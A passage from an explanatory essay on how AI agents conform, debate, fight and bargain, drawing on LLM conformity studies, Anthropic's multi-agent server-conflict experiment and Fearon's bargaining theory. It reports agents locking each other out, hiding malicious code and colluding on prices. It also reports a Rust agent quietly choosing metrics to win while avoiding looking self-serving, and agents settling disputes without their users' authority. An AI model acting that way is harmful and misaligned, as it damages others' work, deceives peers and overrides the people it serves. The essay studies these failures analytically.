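Here m is the share of the group that supports the option minus the share that doesn't, and tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, differs between models. Suppose 70% of the group supports an option, so m is 0.4. An agent with a β of 0 ignores the group and picks the option half the time. An agent with a β of 1 picks it 69% of the time, close to the group's 70%, and one with a β of 3 picks it 92% of the time. When β is above 1, a small majority tends to grow.

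The majority force usually weakened as groups got larger, which limits how many agents can reach a consensus. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still strong enough for consensus at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. More capable models generally followed the majority more closely.

When it doesn't matter which option a group chooses, following the majority is harmless and often useful, as when everyone drives on the same side of the road. It could have helped the two agents in the B-or-S game. But De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found that models also follow the majority when the options are opinions on which they have a preference. They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 pairs of opinions, such as rehabilitative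 versus punitive justice.

A preference adds one more number to the formula, the bias h:

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Suppose β is 2 and the bias h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, the agent picks its preferred opinion 69% of the time. But if only 5% of the group holds that opinion, the agent picks it just 6% of the time. The group therefore keeps its majority opinion, even though every member is biased toward the other one. If h were 0.5, the agent would pick its preferred opinion 17% of the time in the same group. Because that is well above 5%, the opinion would spread until most of the group held it.

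Groups of real models also got stuck on opinions that went against their own preference. Fifty agents running on Gemma 3 27B, starting from an even split, always came to favour gender self-identification over classification by biological sex. When 45 of the 50 started out favouring biological sex, almost every run ended with the group favouring it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups running on the same model came to favour renewables from any starting point. The researchers estimated that a group could get stuck against its own preference on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini.

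These agents have no memory of their last opinion, and the prompt doesn't include it. They therefore have no inertia to counteract conformity, while GPT-4.1 had a great deal in the Reddit debates. A group of agents that remembered their earlier verdicts might be harder to sway, but also harder to correct.

### Personas and beliefs

A model's verdict also depends on the persona it is given. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 500 invented personas that varied in age, gender, country, social class, politics and personality. The models judged 131 disputes between people who knew each other. When two personas running on the same model disagreed, they debated for up to five rounds.

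The personas' politics and personality affected the verdicts most. Authoritarian right-wing personas blamed the author of the story most heavily, and libertarian left-wing ones blamed the author least. Authoritarian personas also argued for longer and reached consensus less often than libertarian ones. A few lines of description can therefore make a model disagree with itself and change how long it argues, so it is hard to tell which values belong to the model and which to the persona.

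Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to find out what models think before they are assigned a side to argue. They asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, the same 300 questions several times, then asked them again in different words. Most of the questions were moral dilemmas. On 155 of them, at least one model's answer changed when the question was reworded. The researchers kept the other 145 questions and treated the stable answers as the models' beliefs.

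The models then debated in front of a judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before some debates, they read a description of a judge who would probably disagree with their own view, then chose which side to defend. They tended to choose the side the judge would favor, but they won more often when they argued for their own view. However, when GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model on both sides of a question, it rated those against the model's own view as better, especially for clarity and relevance.

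A third model judged the debates in this experiment, so the results don't show what would persuade an opponent. But they do suggest that the more convincing argument isn't always the better-written one. Speaking order mattered here too, since the second speaker had an advantage in sequential debates.

### Good reasons or pressure

Consensus would be good evidence of good reasons if the models had agreed because of the arguments' content. GPT-4.1's behaviour makes this doubtful. It read the same sort of explanation from Claude in both formats, and an argument good enough to accept before answering should also be good enough to accept afterwards. GPT-4.1 seems to have given Claude's explanations too much weight in one format, too little in the other, or both.

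The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments had no arguments to read, so only the number of supporters could have swayed them. Group pressure alone can therefore change a model's position, but it may not have done so in every debate, since a model that follows the majority when given no arguments might still respond to arguments when it gets some.

A model could reasonably follow another model by treating its verdict as evidence, as the agents in Aumann's coin example treat each other's figures. But Aumann's agents reach the same probability whoever speaks first, whereas GPT-4.1 and Claude don't reliably reach the same verdict. Another model's verdict is also useful evidence only if that model might have noticed something new. In the Reddit debates both models had read the same post, and in Keshmirian and colleagues' groups the members were also all the same model.

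Some results suggest that the content of an argument matters. Gemma 3 would not settle on fossil fuels however many agents supported them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly followed earlier speakers in the same round, but it often changed its verdict after a round of disagreement, when it had an opposing argument to answer. A better test would show a model the same opposing verdict with a good argument, with a bad one and with none. If the model changed its verdict equally often in all three cases, the arguments would be having no effect.

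People who use panels of models can avoid part of the problem by recording each model's verdict before it sees the others'. If three models independently blame the same person, their agreement is stronger evidence than a unanimous verdict in which two of them had already seen the third's. The panel would then need a voting rule for cases where the models disagree, which brings back difficulties such as the discursive dilemma.

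### How much of this is the prompt

The instructions for a debate were enough to change some of Gemini 2.0 Flash's verdicts. It blamed only the other party in about 27% of the Reddit dilemmas when it judged them alone, but in about 51% in the first round of a simultaneous debate, before it had read anything from its opponent.

Claude was more consistent, but its opening verdicts matched the verdicts it gave alone in only 71 to 78% of dilemmas. Since Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed with each other in 66%, much of their disagreement may be ordinary variation in each model's answers. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, so a rerun could have given a different result for any one dilemma.

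Erisken and colleagues found another weakness when they reversed their statements. One original statement says that it is right to cause extreme pain in an experiment that guarantees a painkiller for millions, and the reversed version says that it is right to let the millions go on suffering instead. The researchers also reversed the answer scale, so a model with a settled view should have given about the same number both times. Most models' ratings of such harmful trade-offs shifted a lot, sometimes from one side of neutral to the other, and groups were no more consistent than single models. The researchers had also chosen a prompt that made most groups converge, so their convergence rates are weak evidence of how groups behave under other instructions.

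Whether a language model conforms to a majority can depend on hints in the prompt. In a 1951 experiment, the psychologist Solomon Asch had people answer easy questions about the lengths of lines after hearing everyone else give the same wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own*, a 2026 paper that adapts the experiment for language models, puts the human rate of conformity at about 32%. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave similar perceptual questions to several models, including Llama 3.1 8B and the open model gpt-oss-120B, and none of them measurably followed the wrong majority. When the prompt named Asch's experiment, the Llama models still ignored the majority, but gpt-oss-120B began to conform. When the prompt also told it to be highly agreeable, it conformed in 97% of trials. It may have been acting out an experiment that it recognised from its training.

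The age of the models also matters, because the debates mostly used models from early 2025 or before, and even the 2026 papers on conformity tested some models that were one or two years old. Sachdeva and van Nuenen warn that their results may not hold for newer models that reason at length before answering. But reasoning alone doesn't seem to stop models from shifting their views in groups, since two of the models that became more utilitarian in Keshmirian and colleagues' groups, QwQ and Qwen3, were early reasoning models.

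Finally, the debates have no real consequences. When Claude concedes to GPT-4.1, no patient it represents loses a hospital bed, and the couple from the Disneyland post will never hear the verdict. The prompt also describes consensus as desirable. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to focus on persuading their opponent instead, the share of debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 that never reached agreement rose from 9.4% to 18.4%. An owner who cared about the outcome could easily write a similar instruction.

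## Claude agents given incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports what happened when the company had its own Claude models share a computer. Unlike language models that debate Reddit posts, which can only change each other's verdicts, agents that share a computer can also destroy each other's work.

In each episode, the researchers started three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine, which the copies shared, held an application's server code, written in the programming language Python. Each copy had full administrative control of the shared machine, so it could shut the others out. The researchers told one copy to convert the code to Rust, another to convert it to Go and the third to convert it to TypeScript. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120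 four-hour episodes with each model.

### Mistaking a stranger for a saboteur

Suppose the Rust agent installs its version and finds a Go version in its place ten minutes later. It reinstalls its own, and the Go version comes back. The Go agent sees the same thing in reverse. Both are following their instructions, but to each it looks as if somebody keeps undoing its work on purpose.

Every model Anthropic tested soon came to this conclusion. The agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' software, and disguised malicious code as something harmless or as another agent's work. By then the suspicion had become true, because the other agents were trying to stop them.

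Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher quoted in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, says two agents could cause a security incident because neither understands the other's "intent or authority". The Rust agent needed to know both, because even if it had guessed that the Go agent meant no harm, it would not have known whether anyone had authorised the Go version.

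### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All the agents except one refused to go on |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going after four hours |

Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 usually settled within two hours.

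In some of the Mythos episodes that Anthropic counts as truces, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and made a truce. The company concludes that a more capable model isn't necessarily more cooperative and may just resort to force sooner.

The 98% also comes entirely from copies of Mythos 5 dealing with each other. The agents that Stastny and colleagues trained on different fairness rules show that agents can cooperate well with familiar partners and badly with unfamiliar ones. A Mythos 5 agent that offered a truce to an Opus 4.6 agent might get locked out.

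### Same values, different orders

This began as a conflict between instructions, not a moral disagreement. The three agents were copies of one model, and there is no evidence that any of them thought Rust was morally better than Go. If the researchers had swapped two agents' instructions, the agents would presumably have swapped sides. The hospital systems that each had to secure the only bed for their own patient had the same kind of conflict.

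The agents faced moral questions when they had to decide what they were willing to do to finish. One Mythos Preview agent considered taking away the others' administrative access. It described this as very aggressive and potentially harmful to "real colleagues", but weighed it against an endless war that would leave the software unusable. The plotters in *Excession* reason similarly about the Affront. But the agent's argument has an obvious gap, because the agent was helping to keep the war going and could have stopped.

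The agents may have sensed that sabotage was wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, a report on pre-release tests, found that the model occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. In some of these cases, measurements of the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware of breaking a rule as it acted.

An agent's beliefs about its rivals' motives also changed how its own conduct looked. Sabotage can pass for self-defence when the rival seems to be a vandal, but not once the rival turns out to be a colleague with different orders. Agents came to see this in many of the episodes that ended in a truce. They left written apologies alongside the code, removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had "behaved badly". Robin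 Hood's verdict on Little John changes in the same way once he considers what Little John believed.

An agent that understood all this still had a user who had asked for Rust. Agents that used force put that instruction above everything they might owe to the others. The passive agents put the others first, but they left the project to whichever agent refused to stop, just as flexible agents in the B-or-S game end up with the rigid agent's favourite outcome. An agent that stops and asks a human does no further harm to the others' work, and its user can still insist on Rust.

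### A contest that one agent expected to win

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter themselves. They agreed to a tournament that compared the application's performance in each language, and the winner would control the code.

One Rust agent's private reasoning shows that it made this proposal because it wanted an objective test that everybody could check and expected Rust to win. It called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". It then looked for measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gracefully gave up their claims to the code.

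The choice of measure can decide such a contest before it starts, as these invented figures show.

| | Requests handled per second | Time to build | Staff who can maintain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 9,000 | 90 seconds | 1 |
| Go | 7,000 | 10 seconds | 3 |
| TypeScript | 2,500 | 20 seconds | 8 |

Each language does best on one of the three measures. The measures treat the agents impartially in that none depends on who wrote which version, but an agent that chooses the measure also chooses the winner. The three fairness rules in the B-or-S game have the same weakness.

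Proposing a test that one expects to win isn't dishonest. People do this in most negotiations, and speed is a good reason to choose a language. But the Rust agent can be faulted for choosing the measures for its own benefit while worrying about seeming to do so. It would have been fairer for the agents to agree on what the application needed before anyone predicted a winner, or to let somebody without a stake choose the measures.

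### What the users lost

Anthropic describes the losing agents as giving up their users' original instructions. This is the main criticism in *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post for people who build such systems. The truce succeeded, but the agents made a deal that abandoned what two of the three users had asked for.

Only one version could replace the original, so no settlement could have given all three users what they wanted. But the contest produced a winner without further damage, which is better for everyone than four hours of sabotage.

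The stronger objection is that the agents had no authority to make the deal. Suppose the third user asked for TypeScript because eight staff members can maintain it and only one knows Rust. The user may never have told the agent this reason, so the agent couldn't consider it when it agreed to a contest about performance. A lawyer who thinks a client should settle has to ask the client first, partly because the client knows things the lawyer doesn't.

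How much this matters depends on who the users are. Three colleagues who had forgotten to coordinate might be glad to get the fastest version and only mildly annoyed that nobody asked them. If the users worked for rival companies, two of the agents would have made a concession they had no authority to make. The agents had been told only which language to use, so they had little basis for guessing which situation they were in.

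A truce in which the agents stop and call a human is therefore better for the users than one in which they choose a winner, even though no conversion is finished that afternoon. Anthropic counts both as truces, so its 98% truce rate doesn't show how often the agents served their users well.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends rules that agents can't negotiate away. The system would limit each agent's use of resources and withhold administrative control. When instructions conflicted, it would halt the work and return the decision to people. It would also check the finished work independently against what the user had asked for, so that agreement between the agents couldn't count as success. This check would have revealed the contest, because two of the three tasks would have failed it.

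### When every copy has the same idea

Using copies of one model may have made both the war and the truces more likely. Three copies that all mistake interference for hostility will all escalate, but if one finds a truce reasonable, the others probably will too. The Go and TypeScript agents may have accepted the contest partly because they and the Rust agent found the same arguments convincing.

Anthropic found this similarity in several other experiments. When 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 of them each started a separate line of work on the code and gave it the same name. They chose the same name because they started out alike, not because they copied each other, as models do when they conform in moral debates. In another experiment, the researchers asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and more than half built one of two kinds of program.

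Similar choices do more damage when the agents compete. Agents that shared a system with limited capacity, and had no other way to coordinate, flooded it with requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

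Agents that are alike can also cooperate too easily. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, with identical costs and instructions to maximise their own profits. Competition should have driven prices down. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings. In a real market, that agreement would have made customers pay more, whereas the performance contest harmed two of the agents' own users.

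Anthropic expects real agents to behave less uniformly, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. That should make simultaneous mistakes rarer, though it could also make a truce harder to reach.

### No reputation and no courts

In Banks's novels, a Mind that betrays other Minds may be shunned for centuries. Anthropic points out that its agents have no reputation to protect, can't take a dispute to court and won't later meet anyone who remembers how they behaved. An agent can break a truce without facing consequences later, so the others have to decide for themselves whether to trust it.

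Two of the experiments tested how well Claude models make such decisions. In one, an agent had to choose between options such as two travel routes, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could identify it only by noticing contradictions. When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

In the other experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact that favoured the right one was known to only one agent. An agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, because members kept their own facts to themselves or didn't press them.

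The turf war has a similar structure. The most important fact was that each agent's user wanted a different language, and each agent knew only what its own user wanted. If all three had announced their instructions at the start, they would have had much less reason to suspect sabotage.

Anthropic notes that making agents more sceptical would help with liars but would make it harder for a lone member with a crucial fact to persuade the group. Human institutions don't trust everyone equally. Courts, for example, protect a lone witness but give less weight to testimony from people with something to gain, so a court would probably have asked someone other than the Rust agent how to run the contest.

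One of the experiments did include a judge. Forty-five agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was new and real. The Mythos Preview group found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. But the group used about four times as many tokens, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the areas the independent agents had to search. Within those areas, the two methods were about equally efficient. The judge had an easier job than a judge in the turf war would have had, because all the agents shared an aim and a security flaw is either real or not.

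Appointing a leader did less good. When groups of 10 to 80 agents built a fantasy game, it made little difference whether the researchers named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. According to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, this leader could not cancel work, control a budget or refer an unclear instruction to a person. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly avoided conflicts in the game by keeping to their own files, which agents can't do when they all have to rewrite the same back end.

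### Foresight and knowing when to stop

Anthropic suspects that successful coordination depends partly on whether a model consistently considers what other agents think and how they will react to its actions. It blames the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on their repeated failure to consider other agents' goals.

The other is whether a model that can work unsupervised also has the judgment to stop when a situation is ambiguous, and either defer to a human or resolve the matter in another way. These two demands conflict. People want agents that overcome obstacles without asking for help, but an agent with a task can see another agent as one more obstacle. An agent that stopped every time it met another agent would be safe but not very useful.

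The performance contest shows that the first component isn't enough. The Rust agent thought carefully about how the others would react, and used its predictions to propose a test that they would accept and it would probably win. Understanding other agents better can help a model manipulate them as well as cooperate with them. The contest also only partly met the second condition, since the agents stopped fighting but didn't leave the decision to their users.

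The source of Mythos 5's restraint is also unclear. One guess, from a short LessWrong post about the study (also titled *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*), is that Anthropic deliberately trained its models to cooperate, rather than the restraint emerging by itself. If so, the truces may depend on how closely a new conflict resembles the training.

Mythos 5 may also behave better when it suspects a test. Anthropic reports that the model can often identify evaluations when asked. But suppressing this awareness didn't dramatically change its behaviour in the company's other tests, which makes it less likely that the agents made truces because they suspected a test.

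### Beyond the staged conflict

The researchers deliberately created the conflict and gave the agents the power to fight over it. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* therefore treats the experiment as a stress test, which can show how such a conflict develops but not how often one occurs. It also points out that Anthropic tested only Claude models and released no code or formal paper, so other researchers can't easily repeat the work.

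Similar conflicts also happen outside experiments. Anthropic writes that behaviour in a real deployment inspired this experiment, but doesn't identify the case. When it monitored Mythos 5's use inside the company, it also found agents on the same machine shutting down each other's programs. This happened in well under one in 10,000 monitored outputs, though few of those outputs can have come from agents with conflicting tasks.

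Testing each model on its own may not reveal the problem. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that the safety properties of individual agents often don't carry over to groups. Each agent in the turf war might have converted the back end without trouble if it had been alone.

Nobody seems to have replicated the turf war exactly. The closest study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks in which simulated users shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and some teams stalled as they grew.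 These problems arose even though nobody had given the agents three incompatible orders and full control of a server, but they varied a great deal between models and settings.

The remedies varied too. Appointing a leader and stating the priorities clearly helped when agents shared a budget, but not in Anthropic's game experiment. For the food orders, Paliskara and colleagues stopped agents from placing an order until they had read their messages. This fixed more of the failed orders than running them again did.

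## Why these conflicts are hard to settle

Fighting usually leaves machines worse off than an agreement would. Three Claude agents can spend four hours undoing each other's work, and the Culture's warships fire on one another. States have the same problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders ever fight, since both sides know that war will harm them and could avoid that harm by making a deal first.

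Suppose two parties want something worth 100. The stronger one has a 60% chance of winning it in a fight, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The stronger party can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and the weaker party 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives the stronger party between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than a fight.

This bargaining range is as wide as the sum of the two costs, which is 20 here. The costs are measured relative to the stake, so the range narrows when the parties care more about winning. A Mind that hopes to spare billions of people from torture cares little about losing a few warships, so it has little reason to settle for less than it wants.

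### Three obstacles to a deal

Fearon considers three reasons why rational parties might fail to reach a deal that both would prefer. They may have private information, they may be unable to rely on each other's promises, or the thing they are disputing may be impossible to divide.

Suppose the stronger party doesn't know how much a fight would damage its rival. There is an 80% chance that the damage would be 10, in which case the rival would concede up to 70, and a 20% chance that it would be only 2, in which case the rival would concede no more than 62. A demand for 62 always succeeds, while a demand for 70 succeeds four times in five and otherwise leads to a fight worth 50 to the stronger party, for an average of 66. The stronger party therefore demands 70 and accepts a one in five risk of a fight that both would rather avoid. The rival can't prevent this by saying that the damage would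 be only 2, because it would say so even if the damage would be 10.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that more capable AI may not settle these conflicts, because they come from the parties' incentives. They are more hopeful about agents that share a goal. In one experiment, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which cars pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2. Because the two models shared the goal of letting the ambulance through, a short conversation could have fixed the problem.

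The Claude agents were more like these drivers than hostile states, because none of them had much reason to hide its orders. But the plotters in *Excession* had strong reasons to keep their plan secret, so better communication between the Minds wouldn't have revealed it.

A deal can also fail because one party will have a reason to break it later. Suppose the stronger party's chance of winning will rise from 60% to 95% next year. It could then demand at least 85, leaving its rival with 15 or less. The rival can expect 30 from fighting today, so it fights, even if the stronger party promises never to ask for more than 60. This is perhaps the best defence of the Machine's attempt to kill Samaritan as soon as it became aware, since Samaritan would only get harder to stop.

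AI systems can avoid a fight even when no court can enforce their promises. The Claude agents that lost the performance contest honoured the result without one.

Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars. Parties can draw lots, take turns, pay each other or link the dispute to another one, and he notes that Mafia families have shared out construction contracts by lottery. Two hospital AI systems competing for the same bed could toss a coin for it. But a possible solution can still be unacceptable. A dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. The two candidates could in principle have ruled in alternate years, but that would have violated too many conventions.

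The two impartial agents failed in the B-or-S game because they followed different fairness rules, not because of any of these obstacles. The parties in the first example could have the same trouble. A 60–40 split would leave each of them 10 better off than fighting. But a party that thinks strength shouldn't affect fairness will want 50–50, which gives the stronger party no more than it could expect from fighting.

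The obstacles may not fully explain wars between states either. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares the outbreak of a particular war to a coin landing heads.

### When compromise itself is wrong

The parties in these examples care only about how much they get, but a party with moral convictions may also object to making a deal at all. Suppose the stronger party thinks it is wrong to share power with a torturer, and counts any such deal as a loss of 25. It now needs at least 75 to prefer a deal to a fight, but its rival still won't concede more than 70. In general, no deal is acceptable to both parties if their objections to compromise add up to more than the costs of fighting.

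A lottery wouldn't help, because the stronger party objects to the deal on any terms. For example, Asimov's robots have a whole galaxy to divide, but their laws would oblige each side to interfere in the other's part. Likewise, the Machine would rather fight a war it expects to lose than share in Samaritan's rule.

Moral convictions can also make a deal easier. If the stronger party hates killing so much that fighting would reduce its expected gain by 40 instead of 10, it can expect only 20 from a fight. It would then accept 45 despite its objection to dealing with a torturer, so deals that give it between 45 and 70 become possible again. Whether moral convictions prevent a deal therefore depends on whether they count more heavily against compromise or against violence.

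A party can also gain by pretending to have principles. If the stronger party convinces its rival that it cannot in good conscience accept less than 69, it will probably get 69. A sensible rival will therefore doubt such claims even when they are sincere.

### Arguing about how to decide

Parties that can't agree on an outcome can look for a fair way to choose one, but if they can foresee which outcome each procedure would produce, they will argue about the procedure instead. The Rust agent looked for performance measures that would make Rust win. In the hospital vote, the choice between counting votes on the conditions and counting votes on the conclusion determined whether the hospital would treat a patient by force.

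The same problem can arise when agents choose between fairness rules. Suppose the agents in the B-or-S game pick one of the three rules at random. The sum gives them 4 and 1, the smaller share 2 and 2, and the product 3 and 1.5. On average, they get 3 and 1.5, the same as under the product rule. An agent that favours the sum can therefore object to this apparently neutral lottery for the same reason it objects to the product rule.

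Stastny and colleagues call rules for moving between rules "higher-order norms". Agents can disagree about these too, which can lead to a regress. The regress can stop if the parties accept a procedure before they know whom it will favour, if they already live under one, as citizens live under courts, or if they would rather accept any procedure than fight. But a stubborn partner can easily exploit an agent that always gives way to avoid a fight, as the section "Two impartial agents that fail to cooperate" explains.

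A powerful outsider could impose an answer. Baumann tested a planning agent that watched other agents learn to play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and gave them extra rewards and penalties. With the planner, agents learned to cooperate where they would otherwise have learned to betray each other. In some games they kept cooperating after Baumann switched the planner off, but in others they needed it to stay on. The planner aimed for the largest total reward, however, so an agent that cared about equality would have good reason to reject it as an arbiter.

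### Mistaken, faulty, cheating or sincerely opposed

When one agent does something another considers wrong, the behavior has at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different response. If the agent is mistaken about the facts, it needs evidence. If it is malfunctioning, it needs repair. If it is cheating, a penalty may deter it. If it sincerely holds different values, the other agent has to bargain with it or learn to live with it.

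The same act often fits several of these explanations. Suppose one partner in five cheats whenever it can, and another one in five follows a fairness rule that entitles it to a disputed coin. The rest leave the coin alone. An agent that sees its partner take the coin should think the partner is equally likely to be cheating or following the fairness rule. If the agent punishes every partner that takes the coin, half of those it punishes will have meant to be fair, and they may retaliate.

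More discussion doesn't always settle a moral disagreement. Fearon follows Harsanyi in treating a lasting disagreement about facts as a sign that someone is hiding something or reasoning badly. That inference fails for disagreements about values, which Aumann's theorem doesn't cover either. Two honest agents with different values could therefore each wrongly conclude that the other is malfunctioning.

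### How the cases compare

The table shows which of these features appear in each case. Some entries are matters of judgement. Colossus and Guardian are missing because the film never shows whether they disagree.

| | Important facts hidden | Promises unreliable | Stake hard to divide | Compromise counts as wrong | Procedure can favour one side | Opponent misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's robots | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | As faulty |
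| The Minds of *Excession* | Yes | Yes | Yes | For some | Yes | No |
| The Machine and Samaritan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None tried | No |
| Machine ethics programs | Sometimes | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | As unethical |
| Two impartial agents | Each other's rules | No | No | No | Yes | As cheating |
| Debating language models | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Claude agents | Each other's orders | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | As sabotage |

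The most widespread difficulty is with procedures. Even in the debates that Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran, where nothing was at stake, the speaking order could change the verdict.

Clearing up a misunderstanding seems to end a conflict only if the parties can accept what they then learn about each other. Many of the Claude agents began with a completely false picture of their rivals and made peace once they had corrected it. The Machine and Samaritan, by contrast, already understand each other quite well, and they fight until one of them is destroyed.

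Agents attack each other in all four cases with unreliable promises. But in the other three cases the agents can do each other little or no harm, so the table can't show whether unreliable promises cause the violence. The table also covers only seven cases, and the fictional ones had to have a plot.

### Trading across a moral disagreement

Different values can also make a deal easier to find. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that are possible only because the parties' moral views differ. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. The gifts would largely cancel out. Both approve of Oxfam, so they agree to give it the $2,000 instead, and each thinks the world is better for it.

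The hospital systems that count lives and years could make a similar trade. In another invented case, they also disagree about whether a retired teacher or a student should get a bed the following night.

| Night | Patient | Average lives saved by the bed | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Man, aged 70 | 0.60 | 6 |
| First | Woman, aged 30 | 0.30 | 12 |
| Second | Retired teacher | 0.50 | 5 |
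| Second | Student | 0.45 | 20 |

The system that counts lives prefers the man and the teacher, while the one that counts years prefers the woman and the student. If they toss a coin each night, they save 0.925 lives and gain 21.5 years on average. But the first night matters more to the system that counts lives, and the second to the one that counts years, so both do better if they give the beds to the man and the student. That saves 1.05 lives and gains 26 years on average.

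The trade depends on trust. By the second night, the system that counts lives has already received its side of the deal, and it could save another 0.05 lives by breaking the deal and choosing the teacher. Ord observes that most forms of consequentialism would require it to do so if nobody could enforce the deal and its reputation wouldn't suffer. A machine with a strict rule against breaking promises would be a better trading partner.

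The systems also need what Ord calls counterfactual trust, which is confidence that the other side would not have done its part without the deal. The system that counts years gives up the woman's bed in return for the student's, which is a bad bargain if its partner would have chosen the student anyway. People find it hard to judge what anyone would have done without a deal, even themselves. With software, it might be possible to run a copy of the partner that has no information about the deal and see what it does.

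Moral trade has other limits. It guarantees an improvement only by the standards of the parties to the trade. The woman and the teacher might well object, since each would have had an even chance in a coin toss. Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour, because an agent might start doing something that others consider terrible so that they will offer it something to stop. And no party will agree to do something that its principles forbid outright, so Asimov's robots would have very little to trade.

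### Reading code, binding promises and merging goals

Machines may be able to reach agreement in ways that people can't, such as by reading each other's code. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, so that two copies could trust each other completely. But changing a single line would end the cooperation, even if the change made no difference to what the program did. Code inspection also requires proof that the code shown is the code running. With today's language models, an inspector would also have to interpret billions of learned numbers. Hammond and colleagues report that the theory is promising but has no practical applications yet.

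A machine could also prove one fact about itself and keep the rest private. In the earlier example, a rival that would lose only 2 in a fight would have reason to prove it, because the stronger party would then demand 62 instead of 70. If a rival offered no proof, the stronger party could conclude that it would lose 10 and demand 70, which the rival would accept. Neither kind of rival would then have to fight. This works only if the rival can give proof that is hard to fake.

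None of this changes what the machines want. Samaritan had already heard at the school that the Machine would rather fight than submit, and reading the Machine's code would only confirm it.

Binding commitments would deal more directly with broken promises, because they make it impossible for an agent to break a promise or leave it much worse off if it does. The hospital system that counts lives could hand control of the second bed to a program that neither side can alter. An AI system might also commit to erasing a secret after using it, which no person can reliably do.

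Hammond and colleagues warn that agents can use the same ability to make threats. Ransomware is more effective if the attacker can guarantee that victims who pay will get their data back. Agents may also race to commit themselves first. If the stronger party binds itself to demand 69 just as its rival binds itself to refuse anything above 51, they will fight, even though both would have accepted 60. The Soviet Union built an automated system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. There would have been little chance of stopping the system, which made the threat believable but also meant that a false alarm could have been catastrophic.

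Bostrom suggests that two machines could go further and merge into one with a compromise goal, but they would first have to agree how much weight to give each side's values. In the invented example of the Machine and Samaritan, the Machine scores human freedom at 70 and Samaritan's rule at 57, while Samaritan scores them at 70 and 95. If the merged system weights both sets of scores equally, freedom gets 70 and Samaritan's rule gets 76, so the system governs people as Samaritan wanted. Freedom would score higher only if the Machine's values had more than about two-thirds of the weight. Because the weights decide the outcome, the machines would have to settle their original dispute before they could merge. They would also need to be sure that neither had kept a copy of its old self, and their owners might not consent.

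### What is different about machines

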